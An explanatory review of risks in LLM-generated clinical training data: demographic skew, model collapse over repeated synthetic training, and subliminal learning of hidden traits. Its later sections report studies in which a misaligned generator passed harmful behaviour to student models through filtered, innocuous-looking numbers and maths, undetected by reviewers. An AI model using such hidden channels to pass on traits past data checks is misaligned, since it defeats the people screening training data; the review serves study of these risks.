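Newer models have not clearly improved. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) used Zack's method on 36,000 cases generated by OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 percentage points in 14 of 18 diseases with o3-mini and in 16 with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 for GPT-4. The split by sex was off by that much in 10 diseases with o3-mini and in 12 with both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4. Both newer models date from early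 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

The team also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 of the cases. The reasoning behind the choice of patient described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group, but never included a rate. Docking and colleagues suggest that the models may be writing a prototypical case rather than drawing a sample. If three quarters of patients with a disease are women, a model that writes the most typical patient every time will write only women. Each request is also separate, so the model has no record of the patients it has already written. Reading one such case does a medical student little harm, but a model trained on a thousand of them learns the wrong frequencies.

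Similar skews appear in narrower studies. In *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, all 40 invented plastic-surgery patients were women, though the prompts did not specify a sex. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that three Chinese models overrepresented male, Han, highly educated and well-paid patients compared with Chinese national data. Men made up 79.2% of one model's hypertension patients, against 42.4% in reality.

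Some evidence suggests progress between model versions. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* compared GPT-4 with its successor GPT-4o on 15 heart and circulation conditions. GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of them, by 30 percentage points on average. GPT-4o overrepresented men in 11, by 19 points on average, but overrepresented women in the other four.

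### How a skewed set of cases changes a student's estimates

A skew in the generated cases can cause a model trained on them to misestimate risk. Suppose a disease affects 10% of men and 10% of women. A hospital generates 10,000 notes, 1,000 about patients with the disease (cases) and 9,000 about patients without it (controls). Women make up 80% of the cases but half of the controls.

| | Women | Men |
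|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 200 |
| Controls | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Share with the disease | 800 / 5,300 = 15.1% | 200 / 4,700 = 4.3% |

A student model that learns these frequencies will estimate the risk at about 15% for women and 4% for men. Overall, 10% of the notes still describe the disease, so checking only the overall rate would not reveal the error. If 97% of the cases belonged to one sex, as with several diseases in Huang's records, the estimates would be about 18% for that sex and less than 1% for the other.

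The distortion remains even if the notes describe symptoms correctly. By Bayes' rule, knowing the patient's sex multiplies the odds of the disease in these notes by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for a woman and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for a man. If a set of symptoms really means a 50% chance of the disease in either sex, the student model would put the chance at 62% for a woman and 29% for a man. Software that advised further tests above 50% would recommend them for the woman but not for the man.

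The harm in this example comes from the difference in the proportion of women between cases and controls. If the generator had made 80% of both groups women, the student would estimate 10% for each sex, though it would have fewer men to learn from. Checking a dataset for this skew therefore requires comparing the proportion of women among cases and controls for each disease, not just counting the sexes across the whole dataset.

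A real student model may not reach these exact numbers, partly because it starts with associations from its earlier training. Huang, Zack and Docking and their colleagues measured what generators write, but they did not train a student model on the skewed records and measure its estimates for men and women.

The closest experiment comes from outside medicine. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, had Llama 3.1 write biographies of people in six professions, such as nurse and architect. Most of the prompts deliberately asked for biased text. They then fine-tuned the same model on mixtures of real and generated biographies, with 5 to 50% generated. The fine-tuned models were better than before at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. They also generally recommended higher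 salaries than before for both sexes, with a larger increase for men.

One set of prompts contained no gender cues and made no attempt to balance gender. The "neutral" text it generated led to the largest disparities of all in a task that involved recommending job candidates. A developer who leaves sex out of the prompt when generating clinical notes is doing much the same thing. On tasks only loosely related to the bias, however, small amounts of generated text often improved the student models' scores, so an average over many tasks could hide the damage.

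In these experiments, the student and generator were the same base model, and the text explicitly described men and women. A later study, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), reports that gaps between groups grow over repeated rounds of training on synthetic text. Another later study, *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), reports that social bias can be passed on through text that does not mention it.

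### What better prompts can fix

*Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* argues that developers can use well-designed prompts to restore a realistic mix of patients, and that demographic bias may be relatively easy to overcome.

General instructions have not worked well against demographic bias. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common each disease is in different groups, its choices hardly changed. Told to avoid bias, it overrepresented women and Black patients for every disease. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review, describes a similar result with self-prompting, which changed the racial mix of patients but did not match it to real disease rates.

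A more reliable method is to have a program draw each patient's sex, age and race at known rates and put them in the prompt, as Poulett and colleagues did for age, sex and allergies. In the example above, this would replace the 80% with 50% and remove the false difference in risk. The program needs the real rate for each disease, which is often not 50%. About 89% of Americans with lupus are women, so a balanced set of lupus cases would teach a student to underestimate women's risk.

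Reliable rates may not exist for small groups or for combinations such as older Asian women with a rare disease. More text cannot make up for missing patients. Koul and colleagues give the example of 1,000 synthetic records made from ten Native American patients. The group looks large in the dataset, but the records still contain only the similarities and differences among those ten people. Their example concerned tables, but a thousand paraphrases of ten notes would have the same weakness.

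Even with the counts corrected, a prompt may specify only a woman with chest pain, and the model's output still determines how she is described, which tests she gets and when she should come back. Zack and colleagues tested such choices by giving GPT-4 fixed cases and changing only the patient's sex or race. On one heart case, GPT-4 rated a stress test as highly important for 71% of men and 58% of women. Across 19 teaching cases, it recommended advanced imaging 9% less often for Black patients than for white ones. In a case of breathlessness caused by a blood clot in the lung, it ranked panic disorder higher among the possible causes if the patient was a woman.

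If a generator's notes ordered the stress test for 71% of men and 58% of women with the same symptoms, training would push the student towards the same percentages. Including equal numbers of men and women in the dataset would not prevent this, and each note could pass review because ordering the test is a judgement call. This is an inference from GPT-4's advice, since Zack and colleagues did not examine treatment in notes that GPT-4 had invented. The effects were also uneven, as changing the patient's sex or race affected the ranking of the correct diagnosis in 7 of the 19 cases, and no group consistently did worse.

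Tone can also convey a stereotype. In *GPT-4 improves sex-specificity in cardiovascular patient education but may perpetuate gender biases*, GPT-4 rewrote heart-health leaflets for men or for women and usually added relevant medical information. Three of the versions for women described women as more emotionally reactive. Four of the seven versions for men left out erectile dysfunction, which can be an early sign of heart disease, even though GPT-4 had been told to include it. The study covered only 14 leaflets, but it shows that adding the right facts about each sex does not necessarily remove stereotypes.

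Not every study finds bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review, cites work in which GPT-3.5 invented histories and skewed diagnoses by race when writing medical reports, but also studies that found no racial difference in the tone of generated health text or in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy. A developer therefore has to test for bias with the generator, disease and type of note actually in use. Poulett and colleagues' pipeline includes one such test, which swaps the patient's gender in finished notes and compares the discharge summaries a model writes from them.

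Another option is to fix a note's medical content first and add the patient's demographic details afterwards. *FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) did this with real notes about glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The language model Qwen first removed every reference to race, gender, ethnicity, language and age from a note. It then wrote five versions with randomly chosen demographic details, changing or adding at most two sentences. Training rewarded the glaucoma model for representing all versions of a note in nearly the same way, so that the representation would reflect the disease rather than the demographic details. The resulting model showed smaller differences between groups in detecting glaucoma. *FairEnc* also trained the part of the model that processes eye images to ignore these attributes, so the rewritten notes do not account for the whole improvement.

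The method has limits in other parts of medicine. Assigning patient details at random removes true links between groups and diseases along with the false ones. It also doesn't work for some notes, since a hospital can't, for example, randomly choose the patient's sex in a note about recovery from a caesarean section.

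## What happens when models are trained repeatedly on generated records

The omissions described so far came from a single round of generation, but over repeated rounds they can build up into model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In early collapse, models lose information about rare cases. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

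### How a rare finding disappears

As with the rare complication at the invented hospital, a finite set of notes can miss a finding by chance, and the next model then gives it less probability. Suppose a finding occurs in 1 of every 1,000 notes. The chance that a random sample of $n$ notes doesn't contain it is

$$P(\text{absent}) = (1 - 0.001)^n$$

If each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training set, the chance that the finding has disappeared grows with every round:

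| Notes per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 53% | 63% | 69% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 4% | 10% | 15% |

A sample can also contain too many cases, so the finding's average frequency over many repetitions of the experiment stays at 1 in 1,000. But once a model is trained on notes that don't include the finding, it can't reintroduce it. After four rounds of 1,000 notes each, the finding has usually vanished, and where it survives, it is about three times too common on average.

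A real language model has one advantage, because it may retain the finding from its original training. But Shumailov and colleagues point out that a model may also be unable to represent the data exactly, and that training may not find the best weights. These errors add to the sampling error and can also produce text that the original model would never have written.

### Four rounds of training on clinical notes

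The most direct evidence from medicine comes from He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They studied what could happen if the model-drafted text now entering hospital records became training data for later models. They fine-tuned a first model, generation 0, on real notes and had it write a set of synthetic notes. Generation 1 trained only on that set, and each later generation, up to generation 4, trained only on the output of the one before it. Nobody corrected the text between rounds.

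Each generation started from the same base model's original weights, so any decline had to come from the training text rather than from training one model for longer.

To measure the decline, He and colleagues used perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. It is the training loss averaged over all $T$ tokens, with the logarithm undone:

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

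A model with a perplexity of 17 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely ones. The best possible value is 1. On 790 notes from the i2b2 collection, which covers several specialties, the results were:

| Text | Different words | Different medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 18,970 | 656 | 17.5 |
| Synthetic 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 80.7 |
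| Synthetic 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 213.6 |
| Synthetic 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440.5 |
| Synthetic 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 786.6 |

In the first round the vocabulary barely shrank, but almost 30% of the medical terms disappeared. Part of this drop is probably because the synthetic text was shorter. The reported ratio of different words to total words implies about 447,000 words in the real notes and 260,000 in the first synthetic set. The later sets were slightly longer than the first, but the number of medical terms still fell by more than half, from 464 to 222.

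These notes came from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. When the same model was trained on 216,307 chest X-ray reports, its vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. The team found no masses, nodules or fractures in the sample of fourth-generation reports it checked.

Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, failed in a different way. When the team trained it on records of glaucoma patients from a Beijing hospital, its vocabulary more than tripled, from 11,195 words to 37,456. Most of the growth came from irrelevant, non-clinical text, while terms for the types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%. A developer who measured only the variety of wording would have thought the notes were improving.

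He and colleagues also tested the invented hospital's planned task by giving a larger version of GPT-2 each patient's diagnoses and medicines and having it write discharge instructions. Useful instructions, such as when to take a medicine or which warning signs to watch for, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words over the generations. The model increasingly wrote generic text, even with the patient's details in the prompt.

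### False reassurance and physicians' corrections

In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a model that writes reports from chest X-rays. They used the same 9,781 real images in every generation, and only the training reports were synthetic. By generation 4, fewer than 1% of the model's reports were unique. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" when a critical finding was present, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the reports became more dangerous because they omitted findings.

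Some of the other X-ray figures in He et al. conflict. The paper reports both a 55% and a 70% fall in an overall safety score, but the drop from 0.843 to 0.381 is 55%. The share of images that the first model classified as normal is 60% in one place and 40.1% in another. Detection of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, falls from 82% to 30% in one analysis and rises from 34.2% to 95.2% in another.

The counting method may have contributed to the pneumothorax problem. The team searched for the names of findings and checked the preceding 30 characters for a negation. In a stock sentence like "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "no" is more than 40 characters before "pneumothorax", so this rule would count a normal report as a detected pneumothorax. The pneumothorax figures are therefore unreliable, but the overall loss of variety doesn't depend on them.

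Two physicians also edited 100 discharge summaries, four for each of 25 patients, until they were clinically acceptable. They did not know which generation of the model had written each summary. They changed 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries and 65.4% from the next model, which was trained on synthetic ones. After two or three rounds of synthetic training, they changed an average of 87.6%. The generator was weak even before synthetic training, since the physicians had to change more than half of its text.

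### Three attempted remedies

He and colleagues tested three remedies for text, using only GPT-2 and 5,000 chest X-ray reports. They mixed real reports into each training set, increased the number of synthetic reports, or filtered the mixture for quality. The filter used a larger version of GPT-2 to turn each report into a list of numbers, which it compared with the lists for real reports. It favoured unusual real reports and synthetic reports that were close to real ones.

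| Training set in each round | Different words, generation 4 | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic | 62 | 211.5 |
| Synthetic, growing to 25,000 | 84 | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 43 | 8.19 |
| 25% real, filtered | 93 | 8.09 |

Perplexity was 6.81 with 50% real reports and 6.21 with 75%. Without real data, it reportedly increased 39-fold, which implies a starting value of about 5.4, so even 25% real data almost preserved the model's ability to predict real reports.

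Adding real data did not preserve the variety of what the model wrote. With 25% real data, the model used only 43 different words, fewer than with no real data. The article gives the starting vocabulary as 3,611 words in one place and 6,025 in another. Filtering raised the count from 43 to 93, which is still far too few for radiology.

Perplexity worsened as more synthetic reports were added. The number of passes through the data stayed constant, so the larger sets also meant more training on synthetic text. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra reports from that of the extra training.

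After four rounds of training without real data, the model's perplexity was close to perfect on its own output (1.08) but 211.5 on real reports, so testing only on synthetic text would have hidden the problem. Mixing in 25% real data reduced the gap between the two scores from 196-fold to 7.7-fold, or to 5.5-fold according to another passage.

He and colleagues conclude that half to three quarters of the training data may need to be real. But their text experiments measured wording, medical terms and perplexity. They didn't show that any of the remedies would bring back missed diagnoses or reduce false reassurance.

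### How the sampling settings affect collapse

The calculation for the 1-in-1,000 finding assumed that the generator draws each token according to its probability, but developers often use narrower settings. In the remedy experiments, He and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability from less likely tokens to more likely ones. If the generator is choosing between two tokens and one has a probability of 1 in 1,000, this setting cuts that probability to about 1 in 19,000. They also restricted each draw to the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If the common findings already fill that 95%, the generator will never write the rare one.

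These settings may help explain why a model that predicted real reports fairly well used a vocabulary of only 43 words in the reports it wrote. The X-ray model used beam search, which looks for a highly probable text and makes no random draws, and so did Shumailov and colleagues. Experiments like these measure the combined effect of narrow sampling and repeated training.

The random draws used to generate text can also make models repetitive when they train on their own output. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) trained eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters for several rounds on their own continuations of Wikipedia text. A computer's random draws start from a number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same draws. When every text in every round used the same seed, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds for one model. The draws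 favoured certain words at certain positions, training made those words more probable, and the same draws then favoured them again.

When Liu and Han gave each text its own seed, the share stayed at 0.999. Five of the eight models drifted only slowly. The other three became incoherent, though their wording remained varied. Two of these were Qwen models, which declined into lists of words in a way that resembled the glaucoma notes.

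Reused seeds probably don't explain He's results, because Liu and Han found no such effect at a temperature of 0.7 and beam search doesn't use random draws. Liu and Han tested this temperature on only two models, however. Their experiment still shows that the speed of collapse in a published study may depend on a technical setting unrelated to synthetic data itself.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

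The main experiments by He discarded all the real notes after the first round. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for large general models, because old data stay on the internet when new synthetic text appears. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves that, for simple linear models, the error keeps growing if each synthetic set replaces the last, but stays below a fixed limit if the sets accumulate alongside the real data.

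Accumulation helps preserve rare findings because the real notes stay in the training set. A finding that appears in one of 1,000 real notes can't disappear entirely from that set, but it can still become diluted. After a generator that never mentions the finding adds four more sets of 1,000 notes, it occurs in 1 of 5,000 notes.

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied what happens when new real data also arrive in every round. Under certain assumptions, they proved that the distance $d$ between the model's distribution and the true one shrinks with the number of rounds $t$, apart from a logarithmic factor in one case:

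$$d \lesssim t^{-\min(p,\,\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the real share of the data added in each round, and $p$ describes how fast the model would improve on real data alone. With any real share above zero, the model eventually approaches the truth, but this may take a very long time. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $p$, halving the upper limit on the error takes four times as many rounds with 50% real data and about 1,000 times as many with 10%.

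Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not directly cover the loss function that language models normally use, so they also fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. The model collapsed with no real data, but with 10% real data its output stayed varied and its predictions of real text kept improving.

This looks much better than He's 43 words with 25% real data, but Wang's team continued training the same model, so it retained something from all the real text it had seen. He's team restarted from the base model and discarded the earlier synthetic sets, so their mixtures did not test accumulation. The experiments also used different kinds of text and measured variety differently.

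Other researchers are less optimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) mentions the argument that accumulating data only delays collapse.

Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "model collapse", for which Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. A hospital would have little reason to be reassured if the error levelled off at twice its original value.

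Schaeffer and colleagues expect large general models to lose some rare data, often at the expense of particular groups, but not to fail catastrophically. That reassurance applies less well to a hospital. Large developers train on trillions of tokens and already hold real text, whereas the invented hospital has 10,000 summaries and may not use real ones at all. If its model writes the next training set, the new data replace the old instead of adding to them. The hospital would probably do this once or twice rather than four times, but in He's i2b2 experiment perplexity more than quadrupled in the first synthetic generation.

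Wang and colleagues show that even with new real data, a model converges on a biased distribution if those data always have the same bias. A hospital that adds notes from the same clinic every year, for example, will get a model that reflects that clinic's patients. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, a review of medical simulation models, recommends capping the ratio of synthetic to real data and permanently setting aside some real examples that no model trains on. A hospital could test its model on these examples after each round of training to check whether it still recognises rare findings.

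## How a trait can pass through text that does not mention it

The main evidence for subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through unrelated text, comes from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026). Its experiments used number sequences, computer code and school mathematics, not clinical text.

### The owl experiment

The experiments share one design:

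1. The researchers take a base model and give it a trait, either by fine-tuning or with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every request. This is the generator.
2. The generator answers requests that have nothing to do with the trait.
3. A filter deletes answers that are in the wrong format or might refer to the trait.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
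5. They ask the student questions that would reveal the trait, and compare it with control students.

In the best-known case, the base model was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and the system prompt told the generator that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. The generator then continued lists of numbers 30,000 times. The filter deleted answers that broke the number format, between 23% and 38% of them across the generators in this experiment, leaving only digits, spaces and basic punctuation. The student trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers, going through them ten times.

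The researchers then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. The student, GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. They found similar shifts for four other animals and five kinds of tree. Students trained on numbers from a generator without a system prompt showed no comparable change, so training on numbers alone was not enough to cause the shift. Numbers from generators with other favourites did not make students name the target animal more often either.

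When the researchers shuffled the numbers, the effect became much weaker, so the student was learning from their order and not just from how often each number appeared.

### Passing on misaligned behaviour

Cloud and colleagues also tested a dangerous trait. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on code with security flaws, which makes the model give harmful answers on many other subjects, an example of emergent misalignment. They had this model write number sequences too, and extended the filter to reject any answer containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

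The student answered eight neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 200 times each, and another model rated the answers. Almost 10% were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for the control students and none for the original GPT-4.1. The control students learned from two other generators, one trained on secure code and the other on the same flawed code, but with requests that explicitly asked for flawed code for teaching purposes. The trait therefore came from how the flawed code had changed the generator's behaviour, since training on such code alone did not produce it.

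The test questions ended with a request for about nine words, one per line, which made them resemble the number task. The researchers found that this format increased the effect, so the 10% figure is not an estimate for everyday use.

A third experiment used ordinary language. The misaligned generator wrote out its reasoning for school mathematics problems, and the filter deleted every solution that had a wrong final answer or that GPT-4.1 scored below 78 out of 100 for alignment. This removed 56% of the misaligned generator's solutions, compared with 12% and 23% for the two control generators. The student trained on the remaining solutions still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder. The controls gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

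A hospital would be using much the same filter if it kept only medically correct summaries and had a second model reject suspicious ones. The mathematics result shows that correct content does not rule out transfer, though a trait might not survive this filter in clinical text.

### Searching the text for the trait

The researchers checked whether students had picked up the traits from subtle references that the filters missed. They read the most frequent number sequences and a sample of borderline mathematics solutions, and found no sign of the traits. In an experiment with computer code, they deleted every sample that contained the animal's name, then asked GPT-4.1 to find even subtle references. It flagged fewer than 1% of the samples, and students still acquired the preference from the rest.

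A model asked to identify the trait behind the filtered data did no better than chance. The judge of the mathematics solutions could barely tell the misaligned generator's work from an aligned generator's.

The researchers also tried in-context learning, which means putting examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. They gave GPT-4.1 nano the same number sequences that had changed its preference in training, up to the entire dataset, and then asked for its favourite animal. It showed no increased preference. So a model can fail to detect a pattern when it reads a dataset and still learn it in training. Asking a language model to review 10,000 discharge summaries for hidden traits would therefore give a hospital little assurance.

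Despite these failures, the text could still contain a meaningful clue. A generator with a preference for cats might, for example, write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. If transfer depended on learned associations like this, adding random noise to the model's weights should blur the associations and weaken transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested this by adding the same noise to generator and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a small Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1. This suggests that the signal depends largely on accidental connections in the weights, which generator and student share because they started as the same model.

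### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that such accidental connections can carry a trait in any neural network. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights that generator and student share. The generator takes one small step of size $\varepsilon$ in a direction $\Delta\theta_T$ that reduces some loss $L_T$, such as a loss that falls as the model favours owls. The student then takes one step in the direction $\Delta\theta_S$ that brings its outputs closer to the generator's, on any inputs whatsoever. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, then

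$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T \geq 0$$

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two updates weight by weight and adds up the results. A positive value means the student moves partly in the generator's direction, and zero means it moves at right angles to that direction. Unless the inner product is exactly zero, a small enough step also reduces $L_T$ for the student, so the student comes to favour owls slightly more even if it imitated only numbers. The inner product is exactly zero only in unusual cases, such as when the trait depends only on weights that don't affect the training outputs.

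The proof works because the same quantity appears twice. The generator's step changes its output on an input $x$ by about $\varepsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta\theta_T$, where the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. To imitate this change, the student moves its weights along the same gradient, by an amount proportional to the change. Taking the inner product with $\Delta\theta_T$ therefore gives a square. For a squared-error loss with a factor of one half,

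$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T \approx \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_i \left(\nabla f_i(x)\cdot\Delta\theta_T\right)^2\right]$$

where $i$ runs over the model's outputs and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the inputs. Squares cannot be negative. The loss that language models use gives a more complicated expression, which cannot be negative either.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0. When asked for a number, it outputs $N = a - 3b$. Its tendency to reassure patients is $R = 2a + b$.

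A developer makes the generator more reassuring by moving its weights in the direction that increases $R$ fastest, which is $(2, 1)$. A step of 0.1 gives weights of $(0.2, 0.1)$, which raises $R$ to 0.5 but also shifts the number output to $-0.1$.

The student sees only that number. Its own output is 0, which is 0.1 too high, and the direction that reduces the error is $-0.1 \times (1, -3) = (-0.1, 0.3)$. The inner product with the generator's direction is $(-0.1)(2) + (0.3)(1) = 0.1$, which is positive. A step of 0.1 gives these results:

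| | $a$ | $b$ | Number output $N$ | Reassurance $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generator | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Student | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.1 | 0.01 |

The student has become more reassuring by copying a number. Its first weight moved in the opposite direction from the generator's, but the change in its second weight had a larger effect.

The result depends on the student and generator sharing a starting point. Suppose the student starts at $(-0.3, 0)$ instead, with an $N$ of $-0.3$ and an $R$ of $-0.6$. Matching the generator's $N$ of $-0.1$ moves it to $(-0.28, -0.06)$, and $R$ falls to $-0.62$. Most of this correction makes up for the difference between the two starting points, which is unrelated to reassurance. In the experiments with language models, transfer was also weak or absent between models with different starting weights.

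### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine how much of a trait will pass. In the example, the student copies the number perfectly but acquires only 2% of the generator's reassurance, and more training on the same output would add nothing. If the training text also depended on a second combination of the weights, such as $a + b$, a student that matched both outputs would end up with exactly the generator's weights and the whole trait. The theorem allows both outcomes. Zhao and Zhong compared 30 real traits and found that some passed to the student much more strongly than others.

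Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments depart from the theorem's assumptions in other ways. Their student models took many training steps, learned from sampled text instead of the generator's full probabilities, and received only the text that passed the filter. In the owl experiment, the generator's preference came from a system prompt, so its weights had not changed. Generators that acquired the preference through fine-tuning also passed it on.

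Later studies have filled some of these gaps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined what happens over many training steps. They used a test that Cloud's team had devised with a small image classifier, which has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and a few extra outputs with no meaning. The generator learns to recognise handwritten digits. The student starts from the same weights and learns only to copy the generator's extra outputs on images of random noise.

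Over 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. When the researchers removed the component that pointed towards better digit recognition from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. In this small network, this alignment lasted well beyond the first step and caused the transfer.

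Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of sampling in language models in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. They represented the trait as a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. The student learned its own vector from number sequences, so the researchers could measure how closely it matched the generator's. The match was almost exact after a few hundred sequences when the student was given the generator's full probabilities at each position. When it was given only the sampled numbers, its vector still fell well short of a match after tens of thousands of sequences.

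Writing numbers depends strongly on some parts of the vector and only weakly on others. Early training mostly recovers the parts it depends on strongly. Recovering the rest takes many more steps, which also amplify the random noise in the sampled numbers. Training on new text averages out this noise, but repeating the same text doesn't. New answers to old prompts helped as much as answers to new prompts.

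Some medical models, such as MedGemma 1.5, learn from a generator's probabilities as well as its text. If such a model shares starting weights with its generator, it might acquire a hidden trait from far fewer notes than a model that learns only from the finished text. This is an inference from results on number sequences.

The training procedure can also matter. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, in which every weight moves in proportion to its gradient. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that plain gradient descent did not pass on preferences in language models, even when it fitted the training text about as well as the usual methods. Those methods, which adjust the step size for each weight, did pass them on. A few weights have very large gradients, which seem to drown out the trait's signal unless the training method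 scales them down. Another team has reported success with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but Blank's team could not reproduce it.

### Tokens at which generators diverge

The theorem shows that the student can move towards the trait, but does not identify which parts of the text cause this. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced the effect to a minority of tokens. They took number sequences from a generator with one favourite animal and checked whether generators with other favourites would have chosen the same token at each position. The choices differed at about 5 to 18% of positions, and the researchers call the tokens at those positions divergence tokens.

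They then trained students with the loss calculated on only some of the tokens. Students that learned from the divergence tokens alone typically still acquired the preference, while those that learned from all the other tokens acquired little or none of it.

In a discharge summary, a divergence token could be as trivial as the choice between "daily" and "once a day". A reader would have no reason to prefer either, and would have to compare text from several generators to see that the choice revealed anything.

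Schrodi's team also found evidence against two rival explanations. The first was that particular numbers are tied to particular animals inside the model, so that making the number more likely also makes the animal more likely. Transfer continued after the team removed the tied numbers. The second was that random sampling gradually reveals the generator's exact probabilities. Transfer continued even when the generator always wrote its most probable token, which removes the randomness. A hospital therefore could not rely on cautious sampling settings to block a trait.

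### Many weak correlations

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer an explanation based on whole texts. They start from an observed regularity in language models. Let $s$ be a system prompt, $p$ a request and $r$ a response. The logarithm of the response's probability is roughly an inner product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the request and response together:

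$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] \approx \langle \psi(p, r), \phi(s) \rangle$$

The vectors have about 10,000 dimensions, which is very few considering how many texts a model can write. This property is called log-linearity. It follows that the effect of a system prompt on any response is also an inner product, where $\varnothing$ stands for no system prompt:

$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] - \log \Pr[r \mid p] \approx \langle \psi(p, r),\, \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing) \rangle$$

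A positive score means the response is more probable with the prompt than without it, even if the response is unrelated to the prompt's subject. Most unrelated responses have a small positive or negative score. Responses written under an owl prompt tend to have positive scores because the prompt influenced which ones the generator wrote.

If the owl prompt makes each of 10,000 number sequences 2% more probable, the difference is too small to notice in any one sequence. But the probabilities multiply, so the whole set is about $10^{86}$ times as probable with the prompt as without it. Training makes the whole set more probable for the student, and one way this can happen is for the student to behave as if the owl prompt were always there.

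If this is correct, the text does not have to come from a generator. Aden-Ali's team took ordinary preference data, in which each request comes with a better and a worse response, and scored each example by how much a system prompt increased a model's preference for the better response. They removed examples related to the target behaviour and trained students on the highest-scoring examples that remained. When the prompt said to answer in Spanish, students trained on the selected English text began answering in Spanish. The method also worked for animal preferences and for an "evil ruler" persona. Developers can use the same scores to screen a dataset.

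*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by one of the researchers, lists the assumptions behind this account. It assumes that fine-tuning mainly changes the model's default vector $\phi(\varnothing)$ and leaves the vectors for requests and responses nearly unchanged. It also assumes that the request and response vectors are similar in different models, which would explain why the selected examples influenced students from other model families. But if these vectors were fully shared, numbers generated by an owl-loving model should influence other models too, and in most of Cloud's tests they did not.

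### Learning through shared layers

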